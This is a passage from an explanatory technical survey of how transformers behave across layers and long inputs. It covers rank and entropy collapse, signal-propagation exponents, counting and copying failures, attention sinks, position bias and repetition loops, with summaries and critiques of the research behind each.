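The constant *c* grows with the weight matrices and the number of heads. If *c* is 1 and *r* starts at 0.5, the bound falls to 0.125 after one layer, 0.002 after two and less than $10^{-8}$ after three. After *L* layers, the starting value of *r* is raised to the power $3^L$, which is why *Attention is Not All You Need* calls the loss of rank doubly exponential. Averaging with fixed weights would only shrink the differences by a constant factor per layer.

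The bound guarantees collapse only if *r* starts below $1/\sqrt{c}$, but in experiments collapse was much more common than that.

### What skip connections and MLPs restore

With skip connections, information can pass through one of the heads in a layer or bypass the layer. The output is a sum over all paths. A network with six layers and two heads per layer has 729 paths, of which 64 go through attention in every layer, 12 go through it only once and one skips it completely. Paths through many attention layers lose rank, but the short ones keep the tokens distinct.

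The formal guarantee is weaker than this picture suggests. It shows that collapse is avoidable, because infinitely many choices of weights preserve all the differences between tokens, but it doesn't show that a typical network avoids collapse. The simplest example sets every value matrix to zero, which switches attention off.

Measurements on BERT, ALBERT and XLNet, three language models from 2018 and 2019, give better evidence. Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas, who proved the theorem, ran 32 Wikipedia excerpts of 128 tokens through each model, before and after training. Without skip connections, the tokens collapsed within a few layers in all three models.

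MLPs should also slow the collapse, because an MLP that amplifies small differences raises the constant *c*. They made no visible difference in this test. However, removing the skip connections gave the trained MLPs inputs unlike any they received in training, so the test is weak evidence about their role in an intact model.

### Why merged tokens stop attention from learning

If all tokens have the same vector, any weighted average of them is that same vector, whatever the weights are. Changing the query or key matrix then has no effect on the output, so the gradient for those matrices is zero and training can't improve them.

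Noci, Anagnostidis and colleagues (2022), in *Signal Propagation in Transformers*, calculated how this happens gradually. They assumed that attention is uniform at the start of training, which becomes exact for very wide random networks, and that all pairs of tokens have the same correlation ρ, which is roughly their cosine similarity. The expected squared gradients of a layer's output are then proportional to

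$$\text{queries: } (1-\rho)^2, \qquad \text{values: } 1+\rho\,(n-1)$$

where *n* is the number of tokens. If ρ rises from 0 to 0.9 with 128 tokens, the gradient for the queries becomes 10 times smaller and the gradient for the values about 11 times larger. A single step size then suits one set of weights badly. Noci and colleagues suggest that this is partly why transformers train better with Adam, an optimiser that adjusts the step for each weight, than with plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD).

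They also found that skip connections only delay collapse. Let α be the factor that multiplies attention's output before the layer adds it to the residual stream. For tokens that start at right angles, with no normalisation and a linear function in the MLPs, their equations reduce to

$$\rho_L = \frac{(1+\alpha^2)^L-1}{(1+\alpha^2)^L-1+n}$$

With α = 1 and 128 tokens, the correlation reaches 0.5 after 7 layers and 0.97 after 12. If α is instead $1/\sqrt{L}$, so that deeper networks add smaller updates, the correlation stays below 0.014 at any depth.

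GPT-2 with random weights is much less extreme. Farid measured an alignment of 0.80 at its last layer, which corresponds to an average cosine of about 0.64. By the formula above, this would reduce the query gradient by a factor of less than three, so rank collapse is probably a mild problem for a 12-layer model of this kind.

Noci and colleagues tested the remedy on German-to-English translation, using a model with six encoder and six decoder layers. They averaged BLEU scores, which measure overlap with human translations, over five runs. SGD with normalisation after each block scored 31.36. Removing normalisation and scaling the updates by $1/\sqrt{L}$ raised the score to 32.79. Adding a factor inside the softmax to rescale the query and key gradients raised it further to 35.69, slightly above the 35.39 that Adam scored with ordinary normalisation.

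This is good evidence for the mechanism, because changing the quantity the theory identifies closed the gap with Adam. But most of the improvement came from adjusting the gradients directly, not from preventing the tokens from aligning.

The effect can also persist after training begins. Noci and colleagues tracked the cosine between tokens during training in models of increasing depth, with normalisation after each block. Without scaled updates, tokens in the deeper models started out more closely aligned and were harder to separate. In principle, the first few training steps could undo the collapse because the earliest layers still receive useful gradients, but this becomes harder when many layers have collapsed.

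### Two exponents computed before training

A linear MLP can't push tokens apart, but a nonlinear one can. Cowsik, Nebabu and colleagues (2024), in *Geometric Dynamics of Signal Propagation Predict Trainability of Transformers*, include this effect. They treat tokens as particles and ask how a layer with random weights changes the distances between them. Three settings control the answer:

- α is the strength of each block's output. The old vector is multiplied by $\sqrt{1-\alpha^2}$, so its length stays bounded.
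- $\sigma_w$ is the size of the random weights in the MLP.
- $\sigma_A$ is the spread of the attention scores.

The tokens start with equal lengths and equal angles between every pair, as in the equal-angle case of the clustering theory. Random layers preserve this symmetry on average, so the whole system can be described by the tokens' common squared length and the cosine of the angle between any two of them. Cowsik and colleagues derive how each block changes these two numbers.

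Attention alone pulls tokens together. If *n* tokens start at right angles, the equations imply that the cosine between attention's outputs is

$$\frac{1+(n-1)\,e^{-\sigma_A^2}}{n}$$

For 256 tokens, this value is 0.99 when $\sigma_A = 0.1$ and 0.37 when $\sigma_A = 1$. When scores are low, attention averages all tokens almost evenly, so every token receives nearly the same vector.

The MLP can do the opposite. Its nonlinear function here, tanh, is steep around zero and flat elsewhere. With large weights, two similar inputs can land on opposite sides of the steep part, so small differences grow. With α at about 0.35, tokens collapse if $\sigma_w$ is below roughly 2. Above that value, they repel one another until the angle between every pair is the same, forming the corners of a regular simplex, the many-dimensional version of an equilateral triangle. Physicists call these two regimes ordered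 and chaotic.

The angle exponent $\lambda_a$ measures how fast nearly aligned tokens converge or separate, and the gradient exponent $\lambda_g$ measures how fast gradients grow or shrink on their way back through the layers:

$$1-\cos\theta_L \propto e^{\lambda_a L}, \qquad \|J_L\|^2 \propto e^{\lambda_g L}$$

Here θ is the angle between two tokens, and *J* is the matrix that describes how the network's final vectors respond to small changes in its input. Such exponents are called Lyapunov exponents. An angle exponent of −0.5 would shrink $1-\cos\theta$ about 3,000-fold over 16 layers. A gradient exponent of +0.5 would multiply the length of the gradients by about 55 over the same depth.

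The two exponents change sign at the same settings in a network made only of MLPs, but at different settings in a transformer. As $\sigma_w$ rises, a transformer's gradients start to explode while its tokens are still collapsing. Cowsik and colleagues therefore proposed that a deep transformer trains well only if both exponents are close to zero.

One way to achieve this is to make α small, for example $1/\sqrt{L}$, so that each layer changes its input only slightly. Another is to balance a stronger attention block with larger MLP weights. At $\lambda_a = 0$, the distance to collapse falls only in proportion to $1/L$, so even a deep network keeps some of the differences between its input tokens.

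In simulations with 16 layers, 256 tokens and 64 dimensions, the equations closely matched the average lengths and angles. They matched the gradient exponent less well when attention was strong, which was also when the simulated values were noisiest. Causal masking breaks the symmetry that the derivation relies on, so Cowsik and colleagues measured the exponents for masked attention numerically. Both exponents were generally higher than without masking, but they depended on α and $\sigma_w$ in much the same way.

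### How well the exponents predicted the final loss

In the main test, Cowsik and colleagues trained 16-layer transformers on Food-101, a set of photographs of 101 kinds of food, rather than on text. They cut each photograph into 64 patches, turned each patch into a 64-dimensional token and trained for 15 passes through the data. They varied α from near 0 to 0.95 and $\sigma_w$ from 0.2 to 4, and calculated both exponents for each setting.

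The lowest loss a network could reach rose as either exponent moved further above or below zero. Having just one exponent at zero did not guarantee a low loss, since some networks with a gradient exponent of zero still had a high one. Cowsik and colleagues then fitted the loss on test images to the larger of $|\lambda_a|$ and $|\lambda_g|$, after giving each a weight and adding a constant. The loss rose steadily with this number until the loss reached about 4.6, the value for guessing evenly among 101 categories.

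This is a real prediction in the sense that the exponents are calculated from the starting settings alone, without information from training. The general idea also predates the data. Researchers showed in 2016 and 2017 that deep MLPs train best at the boundary between order and chaos, and Cowsik and colleagues worked out the boundary for transformers.

The formula for the loss is less impressive, because Cowsik and colleagues fitted its weights and constant to the same training runs it was meant to explain. They call the fit excellent but report no error figure and no test on held-out runs. The theory predicts which settings should be best, but not how much worse the loss will be with other settings.

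Comparing the exponents with simpler rules would also help. Small values of α bring both exponents close to zero, so "keep α small" might already identify many of the good networks. The settings also include extreme values that most engineers would avoid, which makes the task easier. Ranking ten reasonable settings would be a more useful test than separating reasonable settings from hopeless ones.

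The experiment also doesn't show that the fitted formula transfers to language models. It covers one architecture, one dataset and one depth, and only the simulations include the masked attention used in chatbots. *Transformers Get Stable* (2024) supports the broader approach. It gives formulas for how the average size of signals and gradients changes through a transformer, and uses them to choose starting weights that keep both constant. This made it possible to train models with 1,000 layers, which shows that such calculations can prevent failures at extreme depth, but the paper doesn't test whether two exponents predict the final loss.

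### Attention that is too selective

According to the formula for attention alone, a larger $\sigma_A$, which means more spread-out scores, keeps tokens distinct. But *Two Failure Modes of Deep Transformers and How to Avoid Them* (2026) reports that when scores vary too much, each token gives nearly all its attention to a few others, and training becomes unstable. This is called entropy collapse, after the entropy of the attention weights, $-\sum_j a_{ij}\ln a_{ij}$. For 256 tokens, the entropy is 5.5 when attention is uniform and zero when one token receives all the weight.

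By a standard result from statistical physics, if the scores are independent and normally distributed, a handful of tokens starts to take most of the weight once the standard deviation exceeds about $\sqrt{2\ln n}$, where $n$ is the number of tokens. This threshold is 3.3 for 256 tokens and 4.8 for 100,000. The derivation by Cowsik and colleagues assumes that no single token dominates the softmax, so it becomes unreliable beyond roughly the same threshold.

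The spread of the scores therefore has to be large enough to avoid rank collapse and small enough to avoid entropy collapse. *Two Failure Modes of Deep Transformers and How to Avoid Them* analyses a full block, with attention, MLP, normalisation and skip connections, and gives an algorithm that maps which starting settings should make a network trainable. The map is more specific than a general warning about collapse, so an engineer can look up a planned network and then test the prediction by training it.

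### Normalisation and layers that do little

Tokens merge more slowly in pre-norm models, which normalise before each block, and the $1/t^2$ rate that Rigollet gives for them follows from a short calculation. Once tokens are nearly aligned, each attention layer adds about one unit of length in their common direction. After *t* layers a token's vector is about *t* units long, so an update of the same size turns it *t* times less. In the equal-angle case, the gap ε = 1 − cos θ then follows

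$$\frac{d\varepsilon}{dt} \approx -\frac{2\varepsilon}{t}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \varepsilon \propto \frac{1}{t^2}$$

Between layers 10 and 60, the gap shrinks by a factor of 36. In a post-norm model, which normalises after each block and so keeps every vector at length one, it would shrink by a factor of about $10^{43}$. Noci and colleagues also found that tokens aligned more slowly in random networks with pre-norm. When they scaled the updates by $1/\sqrt{L}$, the placement of normalisation made little difference.

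*Attention is Not All You Need* concludes that normalisation plays no role in rank collapse. The results are compatible because its argument concerns networks without skip connections, which have no residual stream that could grow longer and slow the collapse.

But slower collapse also means that the late layers of a pre-norm model may change the result very little, a problem researchers call the "curse of depth". In the calculation above, layer 5 can turn a token's vector by up to 11 degrees, but layer 60 can turn it by only about one degree. When this happens, the model wastes part of its capacity, because late layers take as much compute to run as early ones. The problem can go unnoticed because, unlike in a failed run, the model still trains.

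Small trained networks seem to rely mostly on short paths. *Attention is Not All You Need* reports a test of this on six-layer models that had learned to memorise labels, sort letters or find the outer points of a set. Using only paths that pass through attention once, the models labelled more than 80, 60 and 65 per cent of tokens correctly on the three tasks. Long paths did little better than guessing. The last layers may still be useful, because a path of length one can pass through attention in the last layer.

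Training can also counteract the curse by making later updates larger. Farid found that training made Pythia's layers amplify some differences more strongly, which is some evidence for this, but the measurements are averages and could hide weak layers near the end.

### Use in practice and failures later in training

Current models follow some of this advice. GPT and Llama models use pre-norm. Rigollet lists several systems for long inputs, including Qwen, that make attention more selective as the input grows to counteract its tendency to average over everything. Scaling updates by $1/\sqrt{L}$ was already standard when Cowsik and colleagues published their theory, which they present as an explanation of why the practice works. Farid describes both scaled updates and pre-norm as ways of choosing the step size of the dynamical system that runs through the layers.

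So the theory has largely explained practices that engineers had already adopted. It is unclear whether any laboratory calculates the two exponents before an expensive run. The exponents would be most useful for designs that engineers have little experience with, such as a network with 1,000 layers or a new kind of normalisation.

The exponents also describe only the start of training. Runs like the one in *MSign* fail much later, after the data and the optimiser have shaped the weights. The exponents also could not have predicted which two of the four runs in the study of noisy data would diverge. Those runs differed only in their random seed, and the exponents are averages over random weights, so all four would have the same pair of exponents.

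The same limitation applies to the content of a model's output, because the exponents depend on the architecture and initialisation, not on the training text. Suppose two copies of a network start from identical weights, and one is trained on medical textbooks while the other is trained on invented cures. Both have the same exponents and both may train well, but only the first will give safe advice.

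## Errors in counting, copying and retrieval on long inputs

Several theories imply that attention works less well as prompts get longer. They predict errors when a model counts items, copies text or looks up a fact in a long document. Prompt length is easy to measure in advance. The exponents that describe a network at the start of training are the same for every prompt, so they can't be used to identify which prompts a model will get wrong. The theories based on length have correctly identified some kinds of input that cause trouble, especially long runs of repeated tokens, but none predicts the length at which a particular model will start to make mistakes.

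### Why attention spreads thin

Suppose one token in the input matters, and its attention score is 5 higher than the score of every other token. Among *n* tokens, the softmax gives it a weight of

$$\frac{e^{5}}{e^{5}+n-1}$$

Suppose the relevant token's attention logit is 5 higher than those of the other tokens, which are all equal. Softmax then gives the relevant token about 60 per cent of the attention in a 100-token input, but only about 1.5 per cent in a 10,000-token input. Each irrelevant token adds only a little to the softmax denominator, but 9,999 of them together outweigh the relevant one. Researchers call this effect dispersion.

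A larger gap between the scores would compensate, but a trained model can't widen the gap indefinitely. To keep 60 per cent of the weight among 10,000 tokens, the relevant token would need a lead of 9.6 instead of 5, and every tenfold increase in length would require another 2.3. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* summarises a 2024 proof by Veličković and colleagues, which starts from the model's finite vocabulary. This limits how far apart its attention scores can be. If the highest and lowest scores never differ by more than Δ, no token can receive more than $e^{\Delta}/(e^{\Delta}+n-1)$ of the weight, and this shrinks towards zero as *n* grows.

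The proof doesn't show that the limit matters at the lengths people use. If Δ were 20, one token could still hold 99.8 per cent of the weight among a million tokens. Whether dispersion causes errors therefore depends on the scores a model has learned, which must be measured.

### How two long texts become indistinguishable

In *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks*, Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024) apply this reasoning to the last token, whose final vector determines the next word. They compare a text with a copy that repeats the last token once more, such as a list of 300 ones and a list of 301. They prove that the last tokens' final vectors in the two texts become arbitrarily close as the texts grow, and call this representational collapse. It differs from rank collapse, which makes the tokens within a single text alike.

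Both texts end in the same word, so their last tokens start with the same vector. In the first layer, the extra token gets a share of attention of order 1/*n*, so the two weighted averages differ by a similarly small amount. The skip connection adds identical vectors to both, and the MLP turns similar inputs into similar outputs. The second layer therefore starts with two nearly equal vectors, and the same argument applies to every layer after it.

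A computer stores each number with limited precision, so a small enough difference disappears. If a prompt has 20 tokens of instructions followed by a list of 300 ones, and the last token attends to everything equally, the instructions receive 6.25 per cent of its attention. With 301 ones they receive 6.23 per cent, which changes a vector entry by about 0.0002. Many language models use a 16-bit format called bfloat16, in which neighbouring numbers just above 1 are 0.0078 apart. The change is about 40 times smaller than that gap, so it doesn't register in an entry of that size. If the two final vectors become identical, the model must give both lists the same count, and at least one answer will be wrong.

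The theorem assumes that information about position fades with distance. Barbero and colleagues show why this matters by comparing two lists of scores, one alternating 1, 0, 1, 0 and the other 0, 1, 0, 1. The resulting attention weights differ by 0.92 on a scale from 0 to 2, however long the lists are. A position signal that never faded could therefore keep two long texts distinct. They acknowledge that the position signal from rotary encoding, which most current models use, doesn't always fade. But in their simulations with random queries and keys, the vectors converged under rotary encoding and three alternatives.

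Counting is also difficult because attention averages over tokens, which preserves their proportions but not their totals. Without a causal mask or any information about position, a transformer assigns the same vectors to the digits in "10" and "1100", because half the digits are ones in both. The mask and position information make the two strings distinguishable, but the model still has to learn to compute a total from those signals.

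### Tests on Gemini and Gemma

Barbero and colleagues tested Gemini 1.5, then one of Google's leading models, on lists of ones with a single zero at the beginning or the end. It was much better at naming the first digit than the last. When the zero came last, Gemini began to answer "one" at only about 300 digits. Hinting that the answer might not be a one helped considerably, as did replacing the run of ones with alternating digits.

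Barbero and colleagues attribute the difference between first and last to early tokens having more routes to the end of the text. In each layer, information can stay where it is or move to any later position. In a text of five tokens and a network of three layers, the first token can reach the final position by 15 routes and the last token by only one. They call the resulting loss of information over-squashing. Their formula adds up the attention weights along all of a token's routes to give an upper limit on its influence. A high limit doesn't prove that the first token's influence is high, so the formula makes the result plausible without strictly predicting it.

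Gemini's counting accuracy fell quickly as the input grew, whether it had to add ones, count ones in a list or count how often a word appeared in a sentence. Its most common answer for long lists was 100, which Barbero and colleagues take as a sign that it was estimating the size of the list instead of counting. Asking it to reason step by step did not remove the problem.

The researchers couldn't inspect Gemini's vectors, so they measured collapse in Gemma 7B, a smaller open model. For lists of ones, the difference between the vectors for neighbouring lengths was close to the limit of the number format's precision at about 50 digits. The difference shrank more slowly when the digits varied. Adding a comma after every third digit kept the vectors well apart.

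The paper presents the original failures as its motivation, so the theory did not predict them. The comma remedy is a new prediction, and it was correct about the vectors. To show that collapse causes the errors, one would also have to check whether the commas make models copy correctly, and whether a model's first mistake comes at the input length where its vectors merge.

### Counting and copying in 2026

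Newer models still make these errors. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) tested 205 models by asking them to count identical items in longer and longer lists. In every measurement with a clear result, the model eventually lost count. The median limit was 50 items and the highest was 627, on a test that went up to 3,000. Models have little difficulty with short lists. In *The Position Curse* (2026), the 9-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 counted lists of up to 20 items without error.

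Copying shows the effect of repetition more directly. *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* (2026) tested models on long strings made by repeating a short string and then flipping some characters at random. Among strings of the same length, those with fewer flips contained more repeated stretches, and leading models copied them less accurately. *Copying Under Repetition* (October 2026) found that leading models that copy random strings accurately still fail on repetitive ones. When asked to copy 300 identical characters, Qwen3.5 wrote too many in one case, too few in another and nothing in a third.

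These results support the theory's claim that repetition is a cause of errors. Length alone would not explain why random strings of the same length are easier. But repetition also makes it harder for a model to find its place in a string, so the results don't show that the vectors have merged.

Two findings suggest that counting often fails for a reason other than collapse. *A minimal probe* put a separator between the items, much like the commas that kept Gemma's vectors apart, and models still lost count at a median of 50. *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026) found that the correct count could be read from the vectors of small Llama and Qwen models at every layer after the input. The models gave wrong answers because an MLP near the end overwrote the count. Collapse can't explain those errors, because the models still had the correct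 count when the MLP overwrote it.

Collapse may still set a final limit at much greater lengths, but the theorem gives no figure for it. *A minimal probe* states, "No result predicts or forbids counting at any length." Its 627-item record dates from May 2026, so stronger models may have passed it since.

#### What reasoning and tools change

A model that reasons in writing can record a running total instead of compressing the whole list into one vector, which should help it count. *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026) examines how such reasoning improves counting in long texts. In *A minimal probe*, however, switching reasoning on produced no median gain across 77 pairs of settings for lists of identical items. The same models could keep track of much longer tasks when the running value had a name. One possible reason is that, even with a written total, a model can't easily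 tell which of several hundred identical items it has already counted.

A computer program can count a list of any length, but the model may first have to copy the list into the program, and Barbero and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that copying is one of the tasks that fail. This problem disappears if the program reads the original file directly. Two systems built on the same model can therefore give very different results, so a test of a model with tools has to specify how the data reach the tool.

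### How quickly attention must sharpen

If longer inputs dilute attention, one remedy is to multiply all the attention scores by a number that grows with input length. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers*, calculate how fast it should grow. They use the equal-angle case from the clustering theory, in which every pair of tokens has the same cosine similarity ρ, and set the selectivity β to γ log *n*, where *n* is the input length and γ is a constant.

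A token then adds $e^{\beta}=n^{\gamma}$ to its own softmax denominator. The other tokens together add about $n \cdot e^{\beta\rho}=n^{1+\gamma\rho}$. For long inputs, the term with the larger exponent takes nearly all the weight, and the two are equal when

$$\gamma = \frac{1}{1-\rho}$$

With ρ = 0.5, the threshold is γ = 2. The table shows what one attention layer does below and above this threshold. The cosines are limits for very long inputs, without a skip connection.

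| γ | Weight on the token itself, 10,000 tokens | Cosine between tokens after the layer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1 |
| 2 | 50% | 0.8 |
| 3 | 99% | 0.5 |

Below the threshold, every token averages over all the others, and they merge in a single step. Above it, each token attends only to itself, so the layer leaves the angles unchanged and passes no information between tokens. A skip connection reduces the merging but doesn't eliminate it. The threshold also affects gradients. Below it, almost no gradient passes through attention, which would make training on long inputs hard.

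The change is this abrupt because all the angles are equal. If the cosines instead range from 0.2 to 0.6, for example, tokens draw closer when γ is below 1.25 and do not attend to one another when it is above 2.5. Chen and colleagues prove, under a further assumption about how the cosines are grouped, that for values in between, each token can attend to a small set of relevant tokens, as retrieval requires.

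In the opening example, the same scaling would raise the relevant token's score lead from 5 to 10, because the logarithm of the length doubles between 100 and 10,000 tokens. The token would then receive 69 per cent of the weight instead of 1.5 per cent.

#### Other growth laws and real models

For independent, normally distributed scores, the threshold for entropy collapse grows with $\sqrt{\log n}$ rather than log *n*. *Scaling Limits of Long-Context Transformers* (2026) shows that the two results are compatible, because the right law depends on how the competing scores are distributed. The difference matters in practice because, between 1,000 and 100,000 tokens, log *n* grows by a factor of 1.7 and $\sqrt{\log n}$ by 1.3. An engineer would have to measure a trained model's scores to know which law applies to it.

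Chen and colleagues cite four existing systems that sharpen attention on longer inputs. Qwen and two research designs, SSMax and SWAN-GPT, use log *n*, while YaRN, a method for adapting a trained model to longer inputs, uses $(\log n)^2$. They see all four as support for their theory, but YaRN is a less clear case. A squared logarithm eventually exceeds any fixed multiple of log *n*, so under the theory YaRN would enter the regime where tokens ignore one another on sufficiently long inputs. At practical lengths, the constant factor may matter more than the exponent.

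The Qwen design that Chen and colleagues cite dates from 2023, so here too the theory explains an existing practice. They tested the threshold only by passing random vectors through one untrained attention layer. The vectors merged below the threshold and kept their angles above it. The boundary was sharp in high dimensions and blurred in low ones. This confirms the calculation but doesn't show whether the threshold predicts errors. A more informative experiment would vary γ in a trained model and test whether the model starts to miss facts in long documents at the predicted value.

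### Attention sinks as a brake on mixing

Many attention heads give most of their weight to the first token of the text, which is often only a marker for the beginning. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* argues that this pattern protects the model. The first token's value vector is very short, so a head that attends to it adds almost nothing to the residual stream. For example, one head in Gemma 7B responds strongly when the previous token is an apostrophe and otherwise attends to the first token.

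If sinks exist to prevent too much mixing, they should be stronger in larger models and in models trained on longer texts, because both have more opportunity to mix. Barbero and colleagues tested both predictions in a later paper. To test the effect of length, they trained models of about 120 million parameters on the same total amount of text but with different maximum lengths. The models trained on 128 tokens at a time developed almost no sinks, and those trained on longer texts developed strong ones.

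They tested the prediction about model size on three versions of Llama 3.1, measuring the share of heads that gave the first token more than 80 per cent of their attention on average. The share was 46 per cent in the 8-billion-parameter model, 73 per cent in the 70-billion model and 78 per cent in the 405-billion model. Both predictions were right about the direction. The test of training length is stronger because only the training length changed, whereas the Llama models differ in depth, width and number of heads.

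They also changed "greatest" to "best" in a prompt and tracked the effect through Gemma 7B. The effect spread much further when they removed the marker at the beginning. This fits the theory, but removing the marker also gives the model an input unlike those it saw in training. In a small model that had always seen the marker, removing it raised the prediction error from 2.69 to 7.56, so the removal may cause a more general failure than extra mixing.

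*When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) describes the first token as a kind of bias, a fixed place to put attention that a head doesn't need elsewhere. The two accounts are compatible, since one explains how a sink works and the other why training produces it. The 2024 paper also found that sinks tend to weaken as the input gets longer, as we would expect from dispersion. If sinks do protect against mixing, that protection may be weakest on the longest inputs, though nobody has shown that weaker sinks lead to more errors.

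### Why models fail to keep repeating a word

Some language models, when asked to repeat one word many times, eventually stop and produce unrelated text, occasionally including passages memorised from training data. This is nearly the opposite of a repetition loop, in which a model repeats itself without being asked. *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) traces the failure to the mechanism that creates attention sinks.

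A model has to recognise the first token before it can use that token as an attention sink. In Llama 2, the first attention layer does this with heads that usually attend to earlier tokens rather than the current one. The first token has no earlier tokens, so it attends to itself, and this marks it as first. A few neurons in an early MLP then make its vector very long, and later layers attend to it heavily.

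This mechanism fails on a long run of the same word. The average of many identical vectors is the same vector, so a word that follows hundreds of copies of itself looks like a word standing alone. Yona and colleagues prove that the two become indistinguishable as the run grows, because the share of attention on the text before the run shrinks towards zero. The model then treats the repeated words as first tokens, gives them far too much attention and departs from its task.

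Yona and colleagues provide causal evidence, which is unusual in this field. When they switched off the responsible neurons, the repeated words no longer acquired very long vectors. A small edit to the same mechanism kept the model on its task in the examples they show, and changed scores on five standard benchmarks by less than two percentage points. Certain inputs without exact repetition also activated the same neurons, as the explanation implied they should.

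The theory is much less precise about when the failure will occur. The number of repetitions needed to create a false sink differed about ninefold among four models, and the proof predicts none of these numbers. Some words never triggered the effect in Llama 2, however often they appeared. The way the first layer recognises the first token also seems specific to that model. An engineer could use the theory to decide which neurons to monitor, but would still have to find the dangerous lengths by testing.

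### Position bias and missed facts

Language models often find a fact more reliably near the beginning or end of a long text than in the middle, a pattern called "lost in the middle". In *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) attribute the advantage of the beginning to the causal mask. Every token can draw on the first token both directly and through the tokens in between, and the indirect share grows with each layer. They prove that in a model with only attention, the first token eventually supplies all the information in every other token. Position encodings that favour nearby tokens work against this bias.

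Real models don't behave like this limit, even with 80 layers. Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, attribute the difference to the residual stream, which lets a token keep much of its own information. They describe layer *t* by the matrix

$$R_t = (1-\lambda_t)\,I + \lambda_t A_t$$

Here $A_t$ contains the average attention weights, *I* leaves every token unchanged, and $\lambda_t$ is the share of the update that comes from attention. Multiplying the matrices for all layers gives the predicted influence of each input token on the last one. If λ is 0.1 throughout a 36-layer model, the last token keeps at least 2 per cent of its own information. If λ is 0.5, the guaranteed share is practically zero. With infinitely many layers, the first token has all the influence only if the λ values sum to infinity.

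Herasimchyk and colleagues calculated λ from the sizes of the vectors in each layer. They compared the predicted influence of each input token with a separate measurement of how much a small change to that token affects the output. The comparison covered ten models with 3 to 176 billion parameters and up to three collections of text, 30 combinations in all. They measured the error as the average distance the predicted influence would have to move along the text to match the measured influence, as a fraction of the text's length. The error was 0.62 for attention alone, 0.60 with λ fixed at one half and 0.09 with the calculated values of λ.

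This is a real prediction because λ came from the forward pass and was not fitted to the measured influence. When the researchers strengthened or weakened attention in six models, the theory also correctly predicted the direction of the change in all 24 comparisons.

The improvement over the older theories is less impressive than it looks, because both of those theories put nearly all the influence on the first token. An error of 0.62 for such a guess means that the real influence falls, on average, about 62 per cent of the way through the text. A flat guess, which gives every token equal influence, would have been a fairer baseline. Its average position is 50 per cent, so its error would be at least 0.12, and probably higher because the real influence is concentrated at both ends.

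The main results also use texts of only 256 tokens, with some tests at 2,048, and they measure influence instead of mistakes. Herasimchyk and colleagues leave the link to retrieval errors for future work. The link is uncertain because tokens near the end of the text strongly influence the output in their theory and measurements, yet *The Position Curse* reports that language models struggle to locate the last few items in a list. One could test the link by calculating a model's influence profile, placing the same fact at many positions in long documents, and checking whether the model misses it most often where the profile is lowest.

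## Repetition loops in generated text

A repetition loop, unlike an error on a long input, starts in text that the model itself writes. The model repeats a phrase, a line or a block of code until it reaches its length limit, and each repetition becomes part of the input for the next token. Dynamical theory gives a precise formula for the chance of leaving a loop at a given temperature, but it is much less useful for predicting which prompts will start one.

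Chen and Wang (2026), in *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, trace the research back to Holtzman and colleagues, who documented in 2020 that models produce repetitive text when the decoding method favours the most likely words. In 2021 Fu and colleagues analysed the problem with a Markov model, in which fixed probabilities govern which word follows which, so the chance of leaving a loop is the same on each pass. But in 2022 Xu and colleagues found that the more often a sentence has already appeared in the text, the more likely a language model is to repeat it, an effect they called self-reinforcement. This research concerns loops within a single answer, not the cycles that appear when a model repeatedly paraphrases its own text.

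### The probability of leaving a loop

Suppose a model is repeating a phrase. At each step one token continues the loop, and every other token in the vocabulary is an exit. Let $\Delta_y$ be the logit gap between the loop token and exit *y*. Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax by the loop token's own term gives the probability of staying in the loop at that step:

$$p(T) = \frac{1}{1+\sum_{y} e^{-\Delta_y/T}}$$

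To complete another cycle, the model has to stay at every step of the phrase, so the probability of surviving the cycle is the product of these terms. As the temperature *T* falls, exits with large gaps lose their influence fastest. Eventually only the smallest gap in the whole cycle, Δ, matters, and the probability of leaving during one cycle becomes

$$r(T) \approx m\,e^{-\Delta/T}$$

where *m* is the number of exits that share the smallest gap, usually one.

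For example, if a cycle has a single exit with a gap of 2, the model takes that exit 1.8 per cent of the time at temperature 0.5 and 12 per cent of the time at temperature 1. The chance that the loop lasts 16 cycles is then about 75 per cent at the lower temperature and 13 per cent at the higher one.

Farid points out that this is the same exponential as in Kramers' formula for the ball between two valleys, with the logit gap in place of the hill's height. A sampler leaves the loop in a single draw, so the formula for text doesn't need an approximation for gradual movement like the ball's random climb up the hill.

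Loops are also unusually easy to study. While a loop lasts, its text is known in advance, so a single greedy run yields every logit along it. Researchers can use those logits to calculate the exact probability of leaving the loop at any temperature, without sampling.

### How the barrier grows

Farid used this method on GPT-2 and the 160-million-parameter Pythia model. Each model continued 40 short, neutral prompts for 320 tokens with greedy decoding, and each ended in a loop on 37 of them. The repeated phrases were 4 to 53 tokens long, typically 22 or 23.

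The barrier, meaning the smallest logit gap in a cycle, rose as the loops continued. In GPT-2 its median was 0.36 in the second cycle, 2.33 in the sixth and 3.63 in the twentieth. If we count only the nearest exit, the chance of leaving the loop at a temperature of 0.5 drops from 33 per cent in cycle 2 to 0.07 per cent in cycle 20. Pythia's barrier rose from 0.47 to 2.77 by the tenth cycle. Between the second and sixth cycles, the barrier grew in all 36 GPT-2 loops that lasted long enough and in 35 of 37 Pythia loops. The rising barrier is a measure of the self-reinforcement that Xu and colleagues described.

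Whether a loop can last forever depends on how the barrier continues to grow. Farid proves results for three patterns:

- If it rises by a fixed amount per cycle, the loop has some chance of never ending, whatever the temperature.
- If it rises as γ ln *c*, where *c* is the cycle number, the chance of leaving in cycle *c* is roughly $c^{-\gamma/T}$. These chances add up to a finite total only when *T* is below γ, and only then can the loop last forever.
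- If it levels off at a height $\Delta_\infty$, the loop always ends eventually, but the expected wait grows as $e^{\Delta_\infty/T}$.

A curve that levels off fitted best for 21 of the 36 GPT-2 loops and 26 of the 37 Pythia loops, with median final heights of 4.2 and 3.6. In GPT-2, the distance between a token's last-layer vector and the vector at the same point in the previous cycle fell from about half the typical vector length in the first cycle to about 1 per cent of that length in the twelfth. This may explain the levelling off, because the logits are a linear function of these vectors and the gaps stop growing once the vectors stop changing.

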